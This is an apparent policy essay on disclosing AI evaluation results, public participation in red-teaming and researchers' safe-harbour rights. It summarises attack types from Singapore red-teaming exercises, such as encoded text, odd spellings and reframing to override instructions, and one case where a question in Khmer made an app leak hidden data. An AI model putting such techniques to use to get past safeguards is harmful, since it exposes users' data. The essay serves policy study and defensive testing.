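The public should get a report with enough detail for an outsider to judge the evidence, but not enough to reproduce a dangerous test. ISED would have evaluators state the test's purpose and method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. If the test questions are too sensitive to publish, evaluators should describe how they created and checked them, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

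The uncertainty in a score can change how a reader interprets it. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions, its score could plausibly be between 74% and 89%. A competitor that scored 87 might be no better, but a customer who saw only the two scores would probably assume it was.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency". That slightly overstates the policy's openness, since it would withhold weapons data, jailbreak methods and a large share of the test questions. But its default does make evaluators responsible for deciding what they need to withhold and for describing the rest.

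Some developers might prefer to announce only that a review took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists this as a disclosure option, along with publishing nothing. Naming the developer, the purpose and the dates gives the public limited assurance, but no way to tell what the evaluators found or whether the developer dealt with it. Publishing the findings and the developer's planned fixes would be much more useful, after a short delay if attackers could exploit a flaw before it is fixed.

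The public could also benefit from some information before there are results. Belfield suggests that, before training a model, companies say which internal and outside teams will test it, what support they will have and for how long. People could later check whether the company kept to its plan. This would take little extra work, since the company should already have made the plan.

### What the developer's home government should get

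A home government can act on details that would be useless or dangerous if published. It can warn hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack, prepare the police for misuse, or have its own testers ready when training ends. Belfield would therefore let governments see more than the public does about planned training runs, including the expected dates, computing power and capabilities, the data, and how the company will watch for surprises during training. A company might tell the public only that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, but tell the government which of five standard security levels it has reached and how it protects the model.

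Companies often promise much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 50% on sharing evaluation results with the relevant parties. That developer "aims" to inform the authorities if it judges that a model's critical capabilities pose "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and it does not commit to publishing evaluation reports on the models it releases. The government would hear about a danger only after the company had concluded that its own safeguards weren't enough, so it might hear nothing if the company was wrongly confident in them.

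A company's home government should receive the full findings before release, including serious problems that the company believes it has fixed. The government's experts could then check the fixes, and the company wouldn't have to hand over a copy of the model. The company can reasonably ask which officials will read the report, because a country's intelligence agencies may also want to use a list of weaknesses meant for its cyber defenders.

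### What other governments should get

The home government of most leading developers is the United States, so a rule that stopped there would leave most countries with only the public report. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes how the British and American institutes should share with the rest of their international network. Her framework asks whether the information might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it. A clear yes to either means that they should hold it back, or perhaps share it with a single trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually. The results fall into three groups:

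- **"No brainers"**, which the institutes should share by default: standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- **A "gray area"**: early research, forecasts of capabilities and risks, detailed test methods, and evaluation results once the model is on the market.
- **"High trust" information**, which they shouldn't normally share across the network: results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, company secrets and detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers.

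Sharing the safer material would help the two institutes as well as everyone else. Other countries could take on some of the research, and developers would face fewer conflicting demands. Thurnherr also warns against sharing so much that every institute uses the same methods, since independent work can reveal mistakes.

Her most cautious recommendation is about sharing results before a model's release. Companies could stop cooperating with an institute that did this, and she fears that competitors could exploit a leak. These are serious risks for institutes that depend on voluntary access. But her framework starts from British and American interests, and under it Kenya's institute might learn of a danger only after Kenyans had begun using the model.

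The Canadian institute, usually a recipient, is willing to share more in one respect. ISED says evaluators could securely send documented jailbreak methods to members of the network, whereas Thurnherr would treat detailed test methods case by case. But ISED also wants evaluators to consider carefully what a recipient could infer, so the two positions are closer than they look. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) rates evaluations and shared infrastructure as more challenging areas for cooperation than verification methods and common protocols.

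A compromise would be to share the warning but not the method. Suppose UK AISI finds that an unreleased model can break into software that Indian hospitals use. India doesn't belong to the network, but British officials could tell India's cyber agency which software to repair without naming the model or revealing the prompts. The repair would also protect people against other attackers. The institute could negotiate permission for such warnings when it agrees the terms of access, to avoid a dispute with the developer when a warning is urgent.

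The same approach would work for other countries outside the network. They can safely receive the public findings and the standards and software that Thurnherr would share by default. For anything more sensitive, a country's ability to use a warning and keep it secret is a better test than membership, because a member with poor security may be a riskier recipient than a careful outsider.

### What rivals and business customers should get

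Rival developers most need to know about flaws their own models may share. If a trick defeats one company's safeguards, that company should get the full details first, and others with similar safeguards should get enough to test for it before it becomes public. Rivals don't need the developer's release date, training data or computing budget. They also shouldn't get the withheld test questions, because they could train on them. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety work can also advance capabilities, so a company might have a fair reason to withhold a technique that would make a rival's model more powerful.

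Direct exchanges can raise competition concerns, so Belfield suggests limiting them to what is necessary or sending the information through a third party or a government. An intermediary could describe the flaw without passing on the commercial details.

A club of developers could reasonably reserve its test suites for members who help pay for them, but it would be wrong to restrict urgent warnings in the same way. If a company that hasn't paid doesn't hear about a dangerous flaw, much of the harm falls on its users and on anyone an attacker uses its model against.

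Businesses that build on a model need different information. A bank that uses one to answer customers' questions needs to know how the model behaves in its customers' languages, with the bank's chosen settings and safeguards, but has little use for virology test results. Since its finished product may behave differently from the model alone, the bank also needs enough detail about the method to repeat the relevant tests itself. It should hear promptly when an update makes an earlier result unreliable.

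A developer can give some of this to customers under a confidentiality agreement, but a popular model may have many thousands of business customers. The developer should assume that anything it sends to all of them will eventually become public, and leave out any detail that would be dangerous to publish.

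## Do people exposed to the risk have a claim to take part?

According to the participatory argument, the people who bear the consequences of a model's risks should have a say in which dangers testers look for and how much risk is acceptable. Publishing a report doesn't give them that say, because someone else has made both decisions by the time they read it. Neither decision is purely technical. Suppose a study finds that 12% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory step with a model's help, compared with 8% without it. A biologist can check whether the difference is real, but her training gives her no special authority to decide whether everyone else should live with it.

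### Nearly everyone is affected

Political philosophers call this idea the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that democracy is good for giving people a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. People want that say because without it they are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

The principle is hard to apply because nobody can list the affected people in advance. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, points out that whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who gets to vote. For example, many Kenyans may suffer if a developer releases a model with weak protection against fraud in Kiswahili, but they won't if it holds the model back. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible option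 might affect, though he acknowledges that this means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't do its original job of setting a boundary around the people who decide.

Giving everyone exposed to frontier-AI risk a seat on a testing board would be impractical, because the exposed group could include all eight billion people. A model that helped someone make a pathogen, for example, would endanger even people who have never used a computer.

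Some philosophers would give more influence to those with more at stake. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* finds that this fits best with the view that democracy is a way of adding up people's interests. Weighting influence by stakes makes sense for a companion chatbot, because teenagers and their parents have more to lose than people who will never use it. It makes less difference for a pandemic, which could kill almost anyone. It would also give a large say to the developer's staff and investors, whose incomes depend on the release. One could rank survival above income, but somebody would have to decide on that ranking, and the decision would also affect everyone.

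When many people are exposed to a risk, representation works better than having each of them take part. Most people leave questions such as the safe level of a pollutant to a government they elect, or a union or patients' group they join, and expect it to look after their interests. But they need some way to choose or replace whoever represents them. METR may protect the public well, for example, but the public didn't appoint it.

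Under a narrower principle, only people whom a decision coerces should have a say in it. This is a good reason to let people vote on laws, which the state can enforce against them. But a company that releases a model doesn't order anyone to do anything, so people would have a claim to a say in their own legislature's decisions and hardly any claim to a say in the company's. The principle seems too narrow for dangers that people never agreed to and can't avoid.

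After discussing who should decide, *Defining the demos* considers what the deciders may do. Individuals are free to run their own lives but not to injure others, and a group's freedom to regulate its affairs can be limited in a similar way. On this view, a villager in Laos doesn't need a vote at OpenAI as long as OpenAI doesn't expose her to serious harm. The view is attractive because a company can owe this protection to eight billion people at once. But when the danger is uncertain, someone has to judge how much exposure is too much, and the company has an interest in the answer.

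The all-affected principle is a good argument for giving people exposed to the risk a shared say, mostly through representatives, in testing priorities and in how much risk is acceptable. It is a much weaker argument for letting an individual run the tests, because people can reasonably expect some influence over a safety rule without being allowed to carry out the checks themselves.

### What specialists miss

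A different argument for taking part is that people who speak other languages, or come from other trades and communities, find failures that specialists overlook. It applies most directly to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that a model's weaknesses often differ between groups of people and kinds of use, so a uniform team will miss some of them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had missed.

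Two exercises in Singapore provide more detailed evidence. In November 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural bias, including versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Most of the testers were experts in language or culture, not AI. They had met online beforehand to share examples and vote on the biases that worried them most. The organisers started with categories from an American test, but the Indian participants added caste, and the Vietnamese described a prejudice against young people, the reverse of the usual Western concern about age.

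In the challenge described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the organisers asked testers to write as ordinary users would. One tester told a model in Hindi that her neighbour cooked smelly food and asked which part of India the neighbour came from. The model answered "Uttar Pradesh". Reviewers accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 failures that testers reported, and 86.1% of the accepted failures took a single prompt.

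Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted failures, but this share isn't a failure rate and doesn't show that the models were more than twice as biased outside English. The testers used different prompts on each model, and IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the result.

A second exercise, in January 2026, allows a better comparison. More than 80 testers from 14 countries attempted the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language, trying to make simulated apps reveal hidden data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) divides their attacks into four types:

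| Type of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the request's purpose in its wording | 48% | 59% |
| Using odd spellings or encoded text | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority or social custom | 38% | 26% |
| Reframing the task to override instructions | 46% | 47% |

Odd spellings and codes worked far better in regional languages than in English, while appeals to authority or custom worked worse. A company that tested only in English would have misjudged both. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, describes a participant who spent over an hour trying 58 techniques to extract data from an app in English. When the participant asked in Khmer, Cambodia's main language, whether it knew any special words, the app revealed its data at once.

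One regional specialist also couldn't have replaced the others. The Vietnamese team found a weakness that let them finish their easy tasks within half an hour, but Vietnamese prompts worked less well on apps set up in other languages, such as Malay.

These results give developers a strong reason to invite such people, but they give the people a weaker claim to take part, because it lasts only while they know something the developer doesn't. IMDA plans to turn the 2024 data into automated tests because human testing takes so much labour. A developer with those tests may feel less need to ask anyone. The argument also favours bilingual experts over the people most at risk, who may have neither the education nor the time to take part.

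### Public contests and what came of them

Large-scale public red-teaming began in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Leading AI companies supplied the models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House post (Mislove, 2023), calls the event the first public assessment of its kind. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 suspected failures. Judges accepted 2,702 of these, or about 42%.

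Contestants found it easier to make the models produce false statements than to make them break their own rules. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that 76% of submissions on faulty mathematics succeeded, as did 61% on geographic misinformation and 45% on legal misinformation. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* explains that the organisers released a dataset companies could use to test later models. However, the companies don't seem to have published what they fixed.

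The 2024 contest at DEF CON left a clearer record. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's CSET, calls it "less flashy and more procedural". The 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how they could win cash by showing that the model's documentation needed more information about its purpose, abilities or dangers. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme ruled on the proposed changes. Participants therefore got an answer, but documenting a flaw more fully doesn't remove it from the model.

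That autumn, an online exercise run with America's standards institute, NIST, admitted any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make three models give harmful food advice, plan nonsensical trips and reveal film spoilers (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event on office software, held with a US government partner that the paper doesn't name. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, which ran both events, argue that most countries developing AI could adopt this approach. It may well suit everyday failures, but the exercise with the most open entry had some of the least dangerous tasks.

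Recent public testing is more commercial. Gray Swan, an American security company, runs Arena, a platform where about 15,000 security specialists attack models, including some that haven't been released. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported in October that the new version offered $300,000 in prizes. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* notes that 11 system cards for leading models mention the company. This suggests that developers take its findings seriously, but it doesn't show which flaws they fixed.

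Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, presents it as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. The alliance could bring in some of the knowledge that proved useful in Singapore, but people can still take part only with Microsoft's permission.

### How much power did the participants have?

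The number of people who take part in a test is a poor measure of their influence. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a study of American planning programmes, Arnstein (1969) ranked participation by how much power citizens gained. Her two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not really participation. She considered the next three, informing, consultation and placation, to be tokenism. At these levels people may receive information and give their views, but they can't make sure that anyone acts on them. Placation lets them advise, but the powerful keep the right to decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, where they negotiate as partners, hold a majority of the decision-making seats, or take full control.

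Testing is not a separate rung on the ladder. A tester can have more access than any ordinary citizen and still have no influence over what happens next. The table roughly places some real cases.

| Case | What participants could decide | What others decided | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a system card | Nothing | Everything | Informing |
| DEF CON 2023 | How to attack the models | Which failures counted and what to fix | Consultation |
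| DEF CON 2024 | Which flaws to argue for | Whether the documentation should change | Consultation, with a reply |
| Singapore 2024 | Which biases to recommend as priorities | The final test categories and what to fix | Placation |
| Singapore 2026 | How to attack the apps | The tasks and what to fix | Consultation |

The 2024 exercise in Singapore ranks highest because the participants voted on priorities before the testing began. IMDA and Humane Intelligence still set the final categories, though they followed the discussion closely and left room for country-specific biases. The participants had no power over the developers, who could ignore the report's recommendations, such as telling users how well a model handles their language.

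None of these exercises amounted to a partnership. Participants would need some bargaining power for that, such as the right to add a test that the developer must run before release or to require a written answer to each serious finding.

### Free work and good publicity

A company can invite the public to attack its model, announce how many people took part and then change nothing. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing", and warn that participants often end up doing unpaid or unrecognised work. The organisers' account of DEF CON 2023 wasn't wholly independent, since some of its authors came from Cohere and Google, which had supplied models.

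Even paid testers may earn little. Forbes describes a 23-year-old security engineer who entered more than 1,000 challenges in Gray Swan's Arena in nearly a year and made $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge. He has another job and started entering for fun. But Gray Swan also uses the contestants' attacks to train products that it sells, and investors recently valued the company at $200 million.

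The work can also be unpleasant. Kim and colleagues asked 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul to draw out stereotypes about people like themselves. The participants used their experience of discrimination to find biases and gained a stronger sense of agency, but some of the work caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group. They received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. The researchers had screened applicants and turned away seven who showed symptoms of trauma, giving them information about counselling. Such care would be much harder to provide in an online contest with thousands of entrants.

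These are good reasons to pay people properly, warn them about the material and let them stop, but not to leave the testing to the company's own staff, who may not recognise the insult. Publicity is a harder problem, because a company can treat its testers well and still ignore them. The 2024 contest at DEF CON suggests a modest remedy. Before testing begins, the developer could promise to rule on every confirmed finding by a fixed date and publish its reasons, omitting anything dangerous. The public could then see whether the exercise had changed anything.

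### Deciding without seeing the dangerous parts

Few members of the public could judge whether a virology test is sound, and nobody should post one online for them to assess. This rules out open contests to test for the most dangerous capabilities. But people can help set priorities without handling hazardous material, as participants in Singapore did when they ranked biases before anyone queried a model.

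A citizen panel might decide whether next year's budget should fund a third hacking test or tests of fraud in neglected languages. It could also advise on how much added risk would justify delaying a release. Specialists would estimate the risk and explain how uncertain they were. For sensitive tests, the panel could work from harmless invented examples like those Canada's institute recommends for public reports.

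Whoever briefs the panel can steer it, especially if the members have no other source of information. The panel should therefore hear from experts besides the developer's and be able to call its own witnesses. It would also have to meet before the important choices are made. Leading labs release models so often that a panel convened for each release would usually be too late, but one that met once or twice a year could set priorities for every model until its next meeting.

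Volunteers are a poor choice for such a panel because people who attend a hacking conference, or sign up online to attack a chatbot, are not representative of the public. Any real flaw they find still counts, but the company can't use their participation to claim that it knows what the public will accept.

Choosing panel members by lot and paying them would help, but a small panel can still miss small groups. If 2% of a country's people speak a particular language at home, a random panel of 40 has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including none of them. An organiser that wants that group's view should reserve seats for it and say openly that it has done so.

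Civil society groups could also sit on the boards that choose evaluators. Board members would compare proposals, qualifications and conflicts of interest, and would rarely need to see a dangerous prompt. The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose already includes a committee for comparing bids, which would be a natural place for these seats. Consumer groups have no guaranteed place in writing California's auditing standards.

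A single public member on a board of nine could easily amount to placation. Several members with the power to send a decision back for reconsideration would be closer to a partnership. They would still need some connection to the people they spoke for, because a consumer group, for example, can have its own donors and favourite causes, and may know little about Khmer speakers or hospital patients.

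### People in countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer. Their citizens can't vote for the legislators in Washington or Sacramento who regulate the leading companies, and a principle based on coercion would give them no claim against those companies. But they can lose their savings to AI-assisted fraud just as Californians can. If a claim depends on how much a decision affects someone, theirs is as strong as a Californian's. It may be stronger, since safeguards can be weaker in their languages and their governments may have no institute to test them.

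The argument that exposed people should take part because of what they know also holds. Of the 14 countries that sent testers to Singapore in 2026, only Japan, Singapore and South Korea belong to the International Network, the main forum for government testers. The other 11 included Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Local institutes nominated the testers and checked the translations, so these countries had a real part in the exercise.

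The testers could only try apps that ran on two openly available models, Google's Gemma 3 and a version of AI Singapore's SEA-LION. A Cambodian tester learned useful things about attacks in Khmer, but not whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model would resist them. The developers could fix that without sending an unreleased model abroad, by letting regional teams write the tests and sharing the results with them. The teams should also get to interpret the results. Otherwise their role would be as limited as that of Kenya's institute in the 2025 joint test.

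A claim to control releases is harder to defend. If every country could veto a release, one government could deny the model to people everywhere, including those who would benefit from it. A government can try to keep a model out of its own market, but it can't stop criminals elsewhere from using the model against its citizens. People exposed in that way have a good case for asking for two things that don't require a veto: tests that cover their languages and systems before release, and a warning if the testers find a serious danger.

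Someone still has to speak for the people exposed to the risk. Governments are the obvious choice, but some represent their people badly. Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, and the country's Ministry of Transport and Communications observed the 2026 exercise. A Burmese dissident who fears surveillance is unlikely to want that ministry to choose which privacy tests come first. Universities and independent groups should therefore have their own seats, including some from outside the country when critics at home can't speak safely.

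Small countries might also do better by making requests together. A working group on AI governance from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, also observed the exercise. It could give developers one list of languages and dangers to cover, which would be harder to ignore than separate requests from each country. The list would have to allow for disagreement, because when experts from nine Asian countries voted on kinds of bias in 2024, none made the top three in more than five countries.

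## Does any individual have a right of access?

A joint list from ASEAN would represent Cambodia as a country. A Cambodian researcher might also want something for herself, such as a copy of a test report or the freedom to attack a chatbot in Khmer without losing her account. She could call either a "right of access", but the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld showed in 1913 that the word "right" covers several legal relations.

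She has a *claim* to the report if someone else has a duty to give it to her, and a *liberty* to test the chatbot if she has no duty to refrain. In Hohfeld's strict sense, a liberty means only that she does nothing wrong by testing, and the company may still shut her out. The liberty is of little use to her unless she also has claims against being sued, banned or otherwise punished for the test.

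A claim and a protected liberty lead to different policies. A claim to a report obliges someone to find it, remove what must stay secret and send it, so the law has to settle who does this and who pays. A protected liberty mostly obliges the company to leave her alone. This is easy to provide, but it covers only what she can already reach. She could probe a released chatbot, but she couldn't get an unreleased model or a company's internal records. For those she needs a claim, and human-rights law offers three possible grounds for one.

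### A share in the benefits of science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) makes a similar right binding on the states that have joined it. *General comment No. 25* (2020), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, interprets this right broadly. The committee counts knowledge among the benefits of science, along with products such as vaccines. It also notes that the French, Spanish and Russian versions of the Declaration use the word "participate" where the English has "share". It concludes that everyone, including amateurs, may take part in science and in decisions about its direction.

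The committee says the right contains "both freedoms and entitlements", which is close to Hohfeld's distinction. In the remarks closest to AI testing, it says that people should have access to information about a technology's risks, and that in controversial cases someone should make those risks public so that society can decide whether to accept them.

The duty falls on states, which must not obstruct access to knowledge and must stop private bodies from obstructing it. The committee also wants states to make companies, especially big technology companies, check their effect on human rights. It expects the public to have access to findings from state-funded research, which would include much of UK AISI's work. But nobody can use Article 15 to demand OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model. A state would first have to pass a law requiring OpenAI to hand them over.

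A company might also deny that its internal tests are science. The committee uses a definition from UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, under which scientists validate their work through peer review and by sharing findings and data. Unpublished tests don't fit that definition well. One could reply that a company offering its tests as scientific evidence of safety should share them as scientists do. That is a good argument for sharing the tests, but a weak argument that the treaty requires it.

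Few people have relied on this right. Treatment Action Group (2020), a health campaign, says scholars have called it "the forgotten human right". The committee's comment is authoritative guidance, not a court judgment. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so the treaty doesn't bind the country where most leading developers are based.

The right may be more useful to people who already have access. The committee says that scientists may in principle publish their results, and that states should ensure that any contract restricting publication is reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest. Transluce has agreed not to publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. A government that followed the committee's advice would ask whether delaying publication or removing some details could protect OpenAI as effectively as a complete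 ban.

### Information that a public body holds

Many countries have freedom-of-information laws, which typically let people request documents from public bodies without giving a reason. The duty to respond falls on the public body and covers documents it holds. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights also accepted that freedom of expression can sometimes entitle journalists and campaign groups to information a government already has.

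This ground covers a private company's tests only when a government has a copy. Government institutes do hold results on unreleased models, but freedom-of-information laws usually exempt national security information and commercial secrets. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), an agency may withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and gave the agency under an assurance of privacy. That probably describes much of what developers give CAISI. A request would have a better chance after the model's release, when less of the information is secret.

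Governments can also avoid having to disclose a document by never receiving it, as the American institute might have done under its 2025 plan with Scale AI. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive the redacted version of each yearly audit, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so a request to that office might produce nothing the public can't already read. Where developers supply information voluntarily, a stronger right to government files could lead them to supply less. Such a right would work better alongside a law that requires developers to report to the government and defines in advance which part of the report is public.

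### A warning of serious danger

Italy had a law of that kind when it lost *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), a European Court of Human Rights case about a chemical factory. The applicants were forty residents of Manfredonia, in southern Italy, who lived about a kilometre from the factory. An explosion there in 1976 had released several tonnes of a solution containing arsenic, and 150 people went to hospital with acute poisoning. The factory's operator later refused to let a committee of experts appointed by the district council inspect it.

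Italian law required the company to file a safety report. It also required the mayor and the prefect, the central government's local representative, to tell residents about the dangers and what to do in an accident. The company filed its report in July 1989, but residents still had not received the information when the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994.

The applicants first relied on their freedom to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The commission that then screened such cases agreed with them by 21 votes to 8, but the Court didn't. It held that this freedom basically prohibits a government from blocking information that others are willing to give. In a case like this one, it didn't oblige Italy to collect and distribute information on its own initiative.

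The residents won under Article 8, which protects private and family life. The factory's toxic emissions affected them directly, and Italy had left them without "essential information" they needed to judge the risk of staying in the town. The Court awarded each of them 10 million lire but said it had no power to order the inquiry into health effects they had also requested.

In *Guerra*, the state had a duty to give people the information they needed to assess a serious danger to themselves and their families. The company wasn't a party to the case. In *L.F. and Others v. Italy* (2025), which concerned pollution from a foundry, the European Court of Human Rights left Italy free to use its legal powers against the operator or to negotiate with it. A warning doesn't fulfil all of a state's duties. In *Locascia and Others v. Italy* (2023), the authorities had adequately informed residents of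 the risks of staying in a polluted area, but the Court still criticised the continuing pollution.

*Guerra* could plausibly apply to some AI tests, though no court appears to have applied it to one. Suppose UK AISI discovers that an unreleased model can take control of a certain make of insulin pump. The Convention binds Britain, its officials know of the danger, and the patients are easy to identify. A patient who was warned could ask for a different pump. The case for a warning would be strong once the model was about to be released, or if the developer's own use of it put patients at risk.

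Suppose the institute finds only that the model gives better virology advice than earlier ones. Nearly everyone in the world is slightly more exposed, but no group stands out as the factory's neighbours did in *Guerra*, and an individual can do little with the warning. A court would have to extend *Guerra* a long way to give each of those people a claim to the results. If the state knew nothing because no law required the developer to report, claimants would first have to argue that the state should have found out.

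The Aarhus Convention, which European governments adopted four months after the judgment, gives people more precise rights to environmental information. Anyone can request it from a public authority without stating an interest. The authority must normally answer within a month and give written reasons if it refuses. The applicant can challenge a refusal before a court or another independent body. When there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, authorities must immediately share any information they hold that could help those affected protect themselves.

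The Aarhus Convention's duties also fall on public authorities. Governments that have joined need only encourage companies with a significant environmental impact to inform the public. The Convention might help someone who wanted to know about a data centre's emissions, but a virology test of an unreleased model is hardly environmental information, and the United States hasn't joined. The Convention is mainly useful here as a template for an AI law.

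### The freedom to test

Anyone can open an account with a popular chatbot and probe it, but researchers who do so may lose the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers. The terms of service for popular systems prohibited many of the methods researchers use to find flaws, including jailbreaks, and allowed the companies to close accounts or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised.

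In informal discussions, researchers described how they adapted. Some might choose a milder attack to avoid trouble, or share what they found only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could download it, so nobody could close their account. Longpre and colleagues admit that these discussions can't show how common the problem was, and that they left out anyone who had given up on safety research.

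The proposed remedy has two parts. The first is a *legal safe harbour*, in which a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows the company's published rules for disclosing flaws. In the United States, this would mean giving up claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. Researchers have some reason to worry about such claims. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

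Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company also makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and restores any it has suspended unfairly. With the legal promise alone, a researcher could test lawfully, but the company could still lock her out. In Hohfeld's terms, the legal promise releases her from a duty not to test, and the technical one gives her a claim against interference.

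In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had opened, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question, which left researchers very little to rely on.

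One objection is that criminals will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people do, not on what they call themselves, so someone who misuses a model can be sued just as before. This reply works well for tests of bias or privacy, but less well for tests of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen, because someone who gets a good answer keeps it whatever a court later decides about their motives.

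For dangerous subjects, approving researchers in advance makes more sense. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities or non-profits do this and issue them with traceable access keys. Each institution would choose its own researchers and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has acted as a similar intermediary for research on Meta's social-media data. But the developer would still choose the institutions, and could leave out those that criticise it.

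A company can't promise immunity from criminal charges. The US Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. But a security flaw typically lets an intruder into a system, whereas an AI safety flaw may only make a model say something harmful to the person using it. HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, has asked the department to explain how its policy applies to AI, CyberScoop reports.

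Permission to look for a flaw is worth less if nobody reads the report. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs, and a shared centre to pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw. These measures would give researchers something like a claim to a hearing, in addition to the liberty to look for flaws.

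### Which developers offer protection?

OpenAI has moved furthest on the public record, extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the exact scope was unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief, repeated the earlier finding that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. That month IBM (2025) published a safe harbour of the older, narrower kind, which covers good-faith security research.

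Some companies instead offer money, which is useful but doesn't replace permission. An OpenAI programme gives safety researchers up to $1,000 in credits, but the company's ordinary usage policies still apply to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Other companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report flaws. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI disclosed enough about its AI bug bounty to earn credit and Anthropic didn't. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Meta's bounties cover some catastrophic risks. A bounty rewards a successful report but doesn't necessarily protect someone who finds nothing or looks for a kind of flaw that the programme excludes.

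HackerOne (2026) published a ready-made safe harbour for AI research in January. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them. The safe harbour covers only systems the organisation owns or controls, so a bank could protect tests of its own chatbot but probably not tests of a model another company supplies. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but its announcement names no AI developer that has adopted the new terms.

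Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised not to retaliate against evaluators they admit under it. Other evaluators depend on the wording of each company's policy for protection. All these protections cover only outsiders testing a system they can lawfully use, so they would not have helped the three employees whom OpenAI dismissed.

### The rights of other people

A developer that refuses access may be protecting its users or the public as well as itself. It is most likely to cite its trade secrets, people's privacy and public safety, which don't carry equal weight.

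Trade secrets carry the least weight of the three when lives are at stake. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights distinguishes the human right of authors and inventors from most intellectual property rights, which it regards as serving a social purpose. Italian law once barred officials who read a factory's safety report from disclosing anything they learned from it. A 1995 decree made an exception for a standard information sheet that the company had to complete. The Aarhus Convention also prevents authorities from treating information about harmful emissions as a commercial secret.

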